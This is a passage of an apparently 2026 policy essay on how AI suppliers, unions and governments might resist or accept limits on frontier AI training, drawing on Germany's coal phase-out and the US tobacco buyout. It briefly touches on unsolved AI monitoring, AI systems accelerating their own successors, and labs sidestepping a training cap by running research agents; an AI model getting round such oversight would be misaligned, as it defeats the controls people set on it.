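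The market fall after the November elections is a rough comparison, since investors were then worried about limits on construction. Nvidia did 2.9 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 in September and 4.9 points worse on November 5, while GE Vernova did 8.1 points worse in September and 3.1 points worse in November. The difference makes some sense, because a shortage of grid connections can increase demand for GE Vernova's turbines, while a general slowdown in AI would not. But two days of trading are too few to establish a pattern.

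### Jensen Huang's answer

Nvidia's chief executive was already skeptical of AI warnings. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before the essay, suggesting that alarm about AI and cybersecurity could help security companies find customers.

On September 14, he discussed the warnings onstage at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. He praised the "great courage" of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the danger of AI, but said predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He also said pausing and pacing were voluntary steps labs could take "if they feel that their company is out of control" (quoted in Business Standard, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*).

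Trump then phoned Huang, who put him on speaker. Trump called the fears a hoax and said that slowing AI would help China. "We're not going to let that happen," he added, according to IBTimes Australia's *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*. Huang agreed that the United States shouldn't let it happen, according to *«Τα ρομπότ δεν θα καταλάβουν τον κόσμο»*, a report in the Cypriot outlet Politis. He assured Trump that every industry, company and state would win "in the AI race of America", Scribner reports.

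This was vaguer than a promise to prevent a slowdown, and Huang had just said labs were free to slow down. Reports differ on how much he conceded to Trump. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* says he praised the president for seeing through the complexities, while Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, says he declined to call the fears a hoax.

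Four days later, CBS News released part of an interview in which Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Asked about slowing down, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." According to Free Press Journal, he added that Nvidia would never ship products before they were ready or deliver anything unsafe. Dina sees a reversal of his earlier position. His emphasis did change, but someone can want the industry to move quickly and still think that a lab should stop if it loses control of its systems.

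Huang also said in September that he wanted no new AI laws, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). This fits Nvidia's interests. If one lab slows down voluntarily, its rivals can buy the chips it doesn't order, but a legal limit on every lab would leave Nvidia with few other buyers for its best products.

Huang took this view to the White House on September 29. Stan cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Huang and other executives questioned Amodei there about his public warnings. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. Although Huang, the head of the largest supplier, publicly argued against a compulsory slowdown, he had helped win the labs' support for a voluntary safety accord, which the executives agreed to sign that day.

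Huang probably didn't cause Trump's refusal, since Trump had posted his objections hours before the call. Nvidia's interests were partly aligned with those of Anthropic, which was asking everyone to slow down. According to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026), Nvidia was in talks to become an anchor investor in Anthropic's share offering, and as an investor would have shared in Anthropic's profits.

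### Trump's single conspiracy

On the call with Huang, Trump criticized states that refuse permits for data centers, which he said "make states wealthy". Around the same time, he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way "against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it.

Amodei's plan and the local moratoriums have little in common, but Trump's version gives suppliers a reason to treat them as one threat. An electrician fighting a moratorium might start to see any limit on AI as part of the same campaign. The construction unions already use the argument about China, so that wouldn't be a big change in thinking. If many suppliers came to share this view, their aligned interests could turn into something more like a coalition against a frontier slowdown.

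### The suppliers that stayed silent

Nvidia appears to be the only major supplier that has taken a public position on the pace of AI development. Utilities, landlords, equipment makers, construction unions and county officials kept talking about buildings and electricity.

The launch of the American Infrastructure Alliance on September 28 gave some of them an obvious opportunity to respond. Kenneth Cooper, president of the IBEW, used it to warn against "blanket bans on necessary infrastructure projects", and Michael Coleman of the sheet metal workers' union said that workers and communities should have a say in how data centers get built, TechRadar reports. Neither statement mentions how fast labs should improve their models, although that was the subject of the month's biggest AI story.

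The unions can respond quickly when they feel threatened, as the plumbers' union did when Frank Pallone endorsed a national construction moratorium in July. Its silence about Amodei suggests that it didn't see pacing as a similar threat to its members' jobs. The comparison is imperfect because Pallone was a congressman endorsing a halt already in a bill, while Amodei was a businessman who had written an essay.

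Suppliers may also have stayed quiet because their customers kept signing contracts, which left them little reason to argue with labs about safety. Constellation's shares surged on October 6 after Google agreed to a deal for more power from its nuclear plants, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Up After Constellation, Google Deal* (2026). Constellation's investors remained nervous, and its shares fell more than 3.5% on November 17 as traders waited for Nvidia's earnings and Anthropic's stock-market debut, Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) reports.

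Free riding would also explain the suppliers' silence. Trump and Huang had already rejected a compulsory slowdown, so another supplier could gain very little by doing the same. To do so, the construction unions would have had to criticize OpenAI, their ally against moratoriums. A utility executive who disliked the proposal could have told a senator privately.

Most suppliers' silence is therefore reasonable evidence that they didn't feel threatened by this proposal. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if Congress took up a bill that capped training, particularly one that led labs to cancel orders. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, was the one that spoke, as Olson's theory predicts.

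### OpenAI's two positions

OpenAI is the hardest to classify. It endorsed pacing on September 12, and the following week it acknowledged that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely, Free Press Journal reports. But on September 28, it helped launch an alliance against construction moratoriums.

The best defense of OpenAI is that a moratorium and a pacing agreement would affect competition differently. A moratorium in Ohio could delay OpenAI's campus there while a rival kept training at a finished site in Virginia. An agreement among all the labs would limit both companies. OpenAI could therefore sincerely support the agreement and oppose the moratorium, which wouldn't by itself make anyone's models safer.

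A lab could also use new data centers to serve customers. Suppose a lab's data centers draw 10 gigawatts, half for training and half for running finished models. A pacing agreement then requires it to cut training to 2.5 gigawatts, and the lab later doubles its total capacity to 20. If the agreement caps training at 2.5 gigawatts, all the new capacity goes to customers, and the lab can expand while keeping training at the reduced level. But if the agreement limits training to a quarter of the lab's computing power, training can rise back to 5 gigawatts, its level before the agreement.

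Even under the fixed cap, a lab could use its new capacity to run many more AI systems that do research, without training anything larger. Amodei's main worry is that AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors, and those systems are finished models, run in the same data centers that serve customers. Outside evaluators would therefore need to see what the computers were doing as well as how much power went to training.

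The financial objection may be more serious. OpenAI has to pay for its data centers for many years, and better models make it easier to earn the revenue to do so. A lab that keeps signing leases may sincerely support pacing today but be unable to afford it in three years. This resembles the lock-in Pierson describes, except that the company would be locking itself in.

Skeptics see less tension because they doubt the endorsement. The investor Michael Burry called the labs' warnings "hype and puffery" that covered for slowing growth, Reuters reports. Luria told the L.A. Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. If so, OpenAI would want limits on its rivals and more buildings for itself. But the company was evidently willing to slow down briefly for a specific problem, since it had already paused training of new models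 after the attack on Hugging Face, though it had resumed by mid-September.

OpenAI offered more concessions on construction after the November elections. It promised to avoid nondisclosure agreements, reduce its power use at peak times and set local hiring goals (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). It also promised financial assurances in case it shrank or canceled a project (Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*). None of the commitments listed in either article concerns the speed of training.

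If OpenAI canceled a campus because it was training fewer models, the financial assurances would reduce losses for the utility and its other customers, so they would have less reason to object. But OpenAI would have to pay more to cancel, which gives it another reason not to slow down.

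## Which limits each group would resist, accept or support

The labs' proposal to slow down was too vague for suppliers to know what they would lose. A specific limit would make it easier for each group to decide whether to resist, accept or support it.

The table below compares a six-month pause in training, several years of slower training, a national halt on approving new data centers, and three milder measures. "Soon" means within about a year. An asterisk means members of the group have acted or taken a public position on that kind of limit, sometimes on a state or local version. The other entries are inferences from how each group earns money.

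| Group | Short training pause | Years of slower training | Construction moratorium | Cost-allocation rule | Limit on chip exports | Audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated utilities | Indifferent | Lose later | Lose later* | Gain* | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Chipmakers | Lose soon | Lose soon* | Lose later | Indifferent | Lose later* | Indifferent |
| Equipment suppliers | Indifferent | Lose soon | Lose soon | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
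| Landlords | Indifferent | Lose later | Gain, then lose* | Lose later* | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Building trades | Indifferent | Lose later | Lose soon* | Indifferent* | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Host governments | Indifferent | Lose later | Lose later* | Indifferent* | Indifferent | Indifferent |

Groups don't always act in their financial interest. The owner of the utility Oncor supported the pause in Texas, and more than 100 localities have adopted moratoriums that could cost them tax revenue.

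### Training pauses and construction halts

A short training pause would hurt the fewest suppliers. Analysts told the L.A. Times that current models could keep serving customers, so rent, power sales and property tax would largely continue. Chipmakers are the likely exception, because a lab that isn't planning a larger model may put off its next order. Even they might lose little during a six-month pause if other customers were waiting for the chips.

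Suppliers would accept a pause only if they believed it was temporary. If hyperscalers expected it to last for years, they would first order fewer chips and cooling systems, then fewer buildings. Electricians, landlords, utilities and counties would feel the effects later. A government that kept extending a short pause could therefore face more opposition each time.

A construction moratorium affects the groups in a different order. Scarcity may raise the value of existing sites, though this is an inference. Construction workers lose income as soon as they run out of approved projects. In New York, builders objected the day Governor Hochul issued her order, and one told Construction Dive that it "sends a hell of a message" (Thibault (2026), in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*). Aracich (2026), who heads Long Island's building trades council,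 argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* that the state already had adequate safeguards.

The table's entry for the building trades doesn't apply to all of labor. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, which represents over 22,000 workers in Michigan, has called for a data center moratorium. Its president said most members work in other sectors and get no benefit from the construction, according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026).

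A single state's moratorium poses little threat to chipmakers. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) reports that in October hyperscalers were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions.

Nvidia fought export limits mainly for the chance to win back a market it had already lost, so other suppliers may also fight limits that threaten growth they only hope for.

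Although audits would cost suppliers almost nothing, Nvidia might oppose compulsory ones, since Jensen Huang wants no new AI laws. Construction unions could conceivably support compulsory audits, because they wouldn't take work away from union members. Jacobin argues that public opposition to AI puts these unions in a good position to make demands about safety and job protection.

### Notice, exemptions and minimum payments

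Advance notice lets suppliers finish projects they have started. Digital Realty's average new lease begins about a year and a half after signing, so with 30 months' notice it could open most of the buildings its tenants had already agreed to lease. But that may be too long to wait, since Dario Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months. Notice also gives labs time to train larger models before the deadline and use them afterward. A coal plant's owner can't get around a closure date this way, because it can't generate ten years of electricity in advance.

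An exemption for projects under way protects construction workers and equipment makers, but it can remove most of a moratorium's effect. Based on Rystad Energy's forecast, a halt that exempted approved projects would affect at most about 19 of the 121 gigawatts that developers are expected to finish by 2030. Developers would also rush to get approvals before the halt began.

Guaranteed minimum payments, such as those in large-load tariffs and long leases, make a slowdown less costly for utilities and landlords. A law could strengthen these guarantees at no public expense by stating that a limit on training doesn't release anyone from the contracts. Labs would then bear more of the loss, so they would have more reason to oppose a pause, while landlords would have less. Suppose a lab pays $1 billion a year for a data center and uses half of it for training. During a six-month pause, it would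 owe $250 million for computing power it couldn't use for training, though it might use some of that power to serve customers.

### Germany's coal exit

Governments can also compensate the losers directly. Germany adopted a law in August 2020 to end coal power by 2038, after a commission of political, business and civic representatives proposed that deadline. The law limited coal capacity to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2022 and 17 gigawatts in April 2030, so owners could see years ahead how quickly plants would have to close, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024).

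Owners of hard-coal plants in Germany could bid for payments to stop burning coal early. Seven auctions from 2020 to 2023 awarded payments to 41 facilities with about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), a release from the grid regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator can now order the oldest remaining plants to stop, with 30 months' notice and no payment.

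Lignite, a soft brown coal, is too bulky to ship far, so the power plants that burn it are next to the mines. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90% of the lignite capacity, which made a competitive auction difficult. The government negotiated with them instead and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

These payments also bought the companies' promise not to sue. That promise mattered because Germany's constitutional court had ruled part of the country's nuclear exit law unconstitutional for lack of adequate compensation, as Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-out Case* points out.

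By September 2026, Germany's coal capacity was already below the limit for 2029, and the regulator didn't need to force any closures that year. Collins and Wettengel (2026), in *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*, attribute part of this to carbon prices and cheap renewable energy, which make coal less profitable, so the compensation can't explain all of the decline.

RWE's behavior is better evidence that compensation can turn an opponent into a partner. In 2022 it agreed to close three large units in 2030 instead of 2038, for no extra money. In return, the government let two older units run 15 months longer, while electricity prices were unusually high. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said in August 2026 that the company still planned to leave lignite in March 2030. dpa-AFX's *RWE plant weiter Kohleausstieg 2030* reports that he cited RWE's contract and the law,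 and was willing to keep plants in reserve if the state paid.

The agreement has also survived a change of government. Economy minister Katherina Reiche says the 2030 coal exit in western Germany stands, provided new gas plants can replace the coal ones, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest* (2026). But high energy prices caused by the Iran conflict have led some politicians to call for bringing back reserve plants.

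Most of the public money goes to the mining regions rather than the lignite companies. Germany's federal government set aside €41.09 billion for these regions from 2020 to 2038, according to *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026), a release from the economic research institute IWH. That is more than nine times what the lignite companies were promised. The money pays for roads, railways and research centers, and the government has also moved public offices to the regions. Clean Energy Wire's *First stocktake of just transition funding in Germany’s coal regions* counts about 2,140 jobs in those offices.

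More than four years after the regional aid began, projects were moving slowly and the government had disbursed only a small share of the approved money, according to IWH's *Begleitende Evaluierung des Investitionsgesetzes Kohleregionen (InvKG) und des STARK-Bundesprogramms* (2025). The companies also waited for their compensation, which the European Commission approved for RWE at the end of 2023 and for LEAG only in November 2025, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). An electrician who loses work because of an AI limit couldn't wait that long, so a government would need to have the payments ready before the limit began.

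### The American tobacco buyout

Starting in the 1930s, the US government limited how much tobacco farmers could sell and supported its price. A quota gave its owner the right to sell a certain number of pounds, and many owners rented theirs to other farmers. According to the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, most growers could see by the late 1990s that the program was failing, partly because cigarette makers had begun contracting directly with farmers.

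Congress considered many tobacco buyout bills before it passed one in October 2004. A buyout gained support after a presidential commission and Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, endorsed the idea, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

The law ended both the quotas and the price supports. It paid owners $7 for each pound of quota and growers $3 for each pound they grew, in ten equal annual payments, according to NC State Extension's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2013). A farmer who owned and grew 20,000 pounds would receive $200,000, or $20,000 a year. Recipients could sell their future payments to a third party. The government collected the total, about $9.6 billion, from tobacco manufacturers and importers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

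NC State Extension's *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2013) reports that the number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,234 in 2007, and that many older growers used the buyout money to retire. Some of the decline came from a change in who counted as a tobacco farmer.

But the law removed the old limits on growing tobacco, so anyone could grow as much as they liked, anywhere. The average farm growing flue-cured tobacco, a type used in cigarettes, expanded from 32 acres to 84, and lower prices revived demand, especially for exports, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. The buyout worked as a way to end a farm program, but it would be a poor model for a limit on AI unless the payments came with conditions. For example, a government that compensated a landlord for losing one lab's training work would gain nothing if the landlord rented the same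 space to another lab for training.

Some earlier buyout bills would also have given the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products. The final law left this out, and Congress didn't grant the authority until 2009. If an AI law compensated suppliers first and left the limit for later, the limit could also take years to pass.

### What it would cost to compensate AI suppliers

Compensating workers would be expensive but possible. Local 26, the electricians' union around Washington, expects its members to work more than 33 million hours in 2026. Experienced electricians there earn $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits, according to The Iola Register's opinion piece for the union, *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*. If a limit eliminated a quarter of those hours, fully replacing the pay and benefits would cost up to about $760 million a year. The actual cost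 would be lower, because apprentices earn less and a program would probably replace only part of each worker's income.

The government could collect the money from the industry, as it did for tobacco. A 1% levy on what the four largest hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026 would raise about $7.3 billion a year. That could support nearly ten locals as badly affected as this one, or help host counties through a temporary loss of tax revenue.

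The levy would not go far with chipmakers. Nvidia earned $65 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If a limit cut its profit by 25%, compensating it for a year would cost about $65 billion, or almost nine years of levy revenue. Paying workers and host governments is therefore much more realistic than paying everyone. Nvidia would probably still oppose the limit, but with fewer sympathetic allies.

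### Losses of expected growth

One objection is that even a mild limit causes losses, because investors and governments have already counted on growth. Under a common formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the return investors require minus the expected growth rate of payouts. If a company will pay $10 per share next year, investors require 9% and they expect 5% growth, the share is worth $10 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $250. If a limit lowers expected growth to 4%, the share's value falls by a fifth to $200, even though the company is still expected to pay more every year.

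Budgets have the same problem in places like Loudoun County, which has planned its spending around rising data-center revenue.

A government doesn't have to compensate people for all the profits they hoped to make. It can cover wages, debts and unfinished work, and let investors bear the risk they took. Germany's revised calculation of RWE's compensation didn't count profits lost more than three years after each plant's scheduled closure. A similar rule for AI would exclude most of the expected growth that makes suppliers' shares so expensive.

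This makes compensation affordable, but it doesn't stop share prices from falling on the day the government announces a limit. If Anton Leicht is right about politicians and the stock market, that fall could defeat the limit before anyone negotiates over compensation. Gradual limits would probably help, as would share price gains at the hyperscalers if a slowdown let them spend less.

### Inflated claims

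Suppliers know their own finances much better than the government does, so an offer of compensation gives them a reason to exaggerate their losses. Estimates of fair compensation differed widely in Germany's lignite deal. Ember's *Germany’s flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021), an analysis commissioned by Greenpeace, calculated that the two lignite companies should receive only €343 million. Most of the difference came from assumptions about future prices, how much the companies could save by closing, and how many years of profit to count.

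The European Commission also doubted Germany's original assumption that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. Der Spiegel reported that LEAG might receive up to €1.75 billion for closures it had already planned. LEAG called the claim unfounded, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German lignite operator rejects media report*.

Ember may have underestimated the losses, because electricity prices rose sharply after it published its analysis. Germany later estimated that eight RWE plants alone had lost about €2.2 billion in profits, more than the compensation's present value of €1.7 billion. But nobody knew in 2020 that prices would rise so much, so the later estimate doesn't show that the original one was right.

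A government can set compensation by formula instead of paying a fixed sum, as Öko-Institut's *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants* recommended. Germany eventually did this for LEAG. It will calculate the company's lost profits when each plant closes and pay at most €1.75 billion for lost profits and other costs combined, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

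Auctions can also discourage companies from exaggerating, since one that asks for too much may get nothing. The hard-coal auctions show that this effect depends on competition.

| Auction results | Capacity sought, MW | Winning bids, MW | Average price per MW | Highest winning bid per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €66,259 | €150,000 |
| July 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | €102,799 | €155,000 |
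| August 2023 | 542 | About 280 | Not given | €85,200 |

In the first auction, owners offered more capacity than the government wanted, and the average price was well below the legal maximum of €165,000, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). In the third, too few owners took part, so even the most expensive bids won, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). The last auction also had too few bidders, but bids were lower. By then, the law had reduced the maximum price, and owners who didn't bid risked being ordered to close later without compensation.

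A government might be able to use an auction to pay data-center developers to give up approved sites, because there are many developers. It would pay those who asked for the least. But it would have to exclude speculative projects, or it would pay developers to cancel data centers they were never going to build. Auctions wouldn't work for the most advanced AI chips or chip-making machines, because very few companies make them.

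### Whether an acceptable limit would slow AI

The most serious objection is that suppliers accept only limits that do little. Nearly every group is indifferent to audits, which a lab can pass without slowing down. Exempting approved projects would still allow most of the expected construction.

But a limit's cost to suppliers is only loosely related to how much it slows AI. A strict six-month training pause would stop work on new models while costing most suppliers very little. A construction moratorium puts electricians out of work and may hardly slow a lab that already has its data centers. A government that wants to slow frontier AI without fighting the building trades should therefore limit training and let construction continue. The danger is that labs would use the new data centers to run AI systems that do research, or to train much larger models as soon as the pause ended.

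Germany's coal phase-out also shows that companies can accept a complete end to a business if the terms are good enough. AI suppliers would want much better terms, though, because they would be giving up years of expected growth, while coal was already losing to cheaper alternatives.

A government could start with a limit that suppliers barely notice and tighten it on dates written into the law, as Germany did with coal. Suppliers would have time to find other customers, and each step would hurt fewer of them than imposing the full limit at once. But they would also have several chances to lobby against the next step, and AI might advance faster than the limits tightened. This approach is more promising for a slowdown planned over several years than for an emergency. In an emergency, suppliers would resist a short training pause less than a halt on construction, although the labs could still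 refuse to pause.
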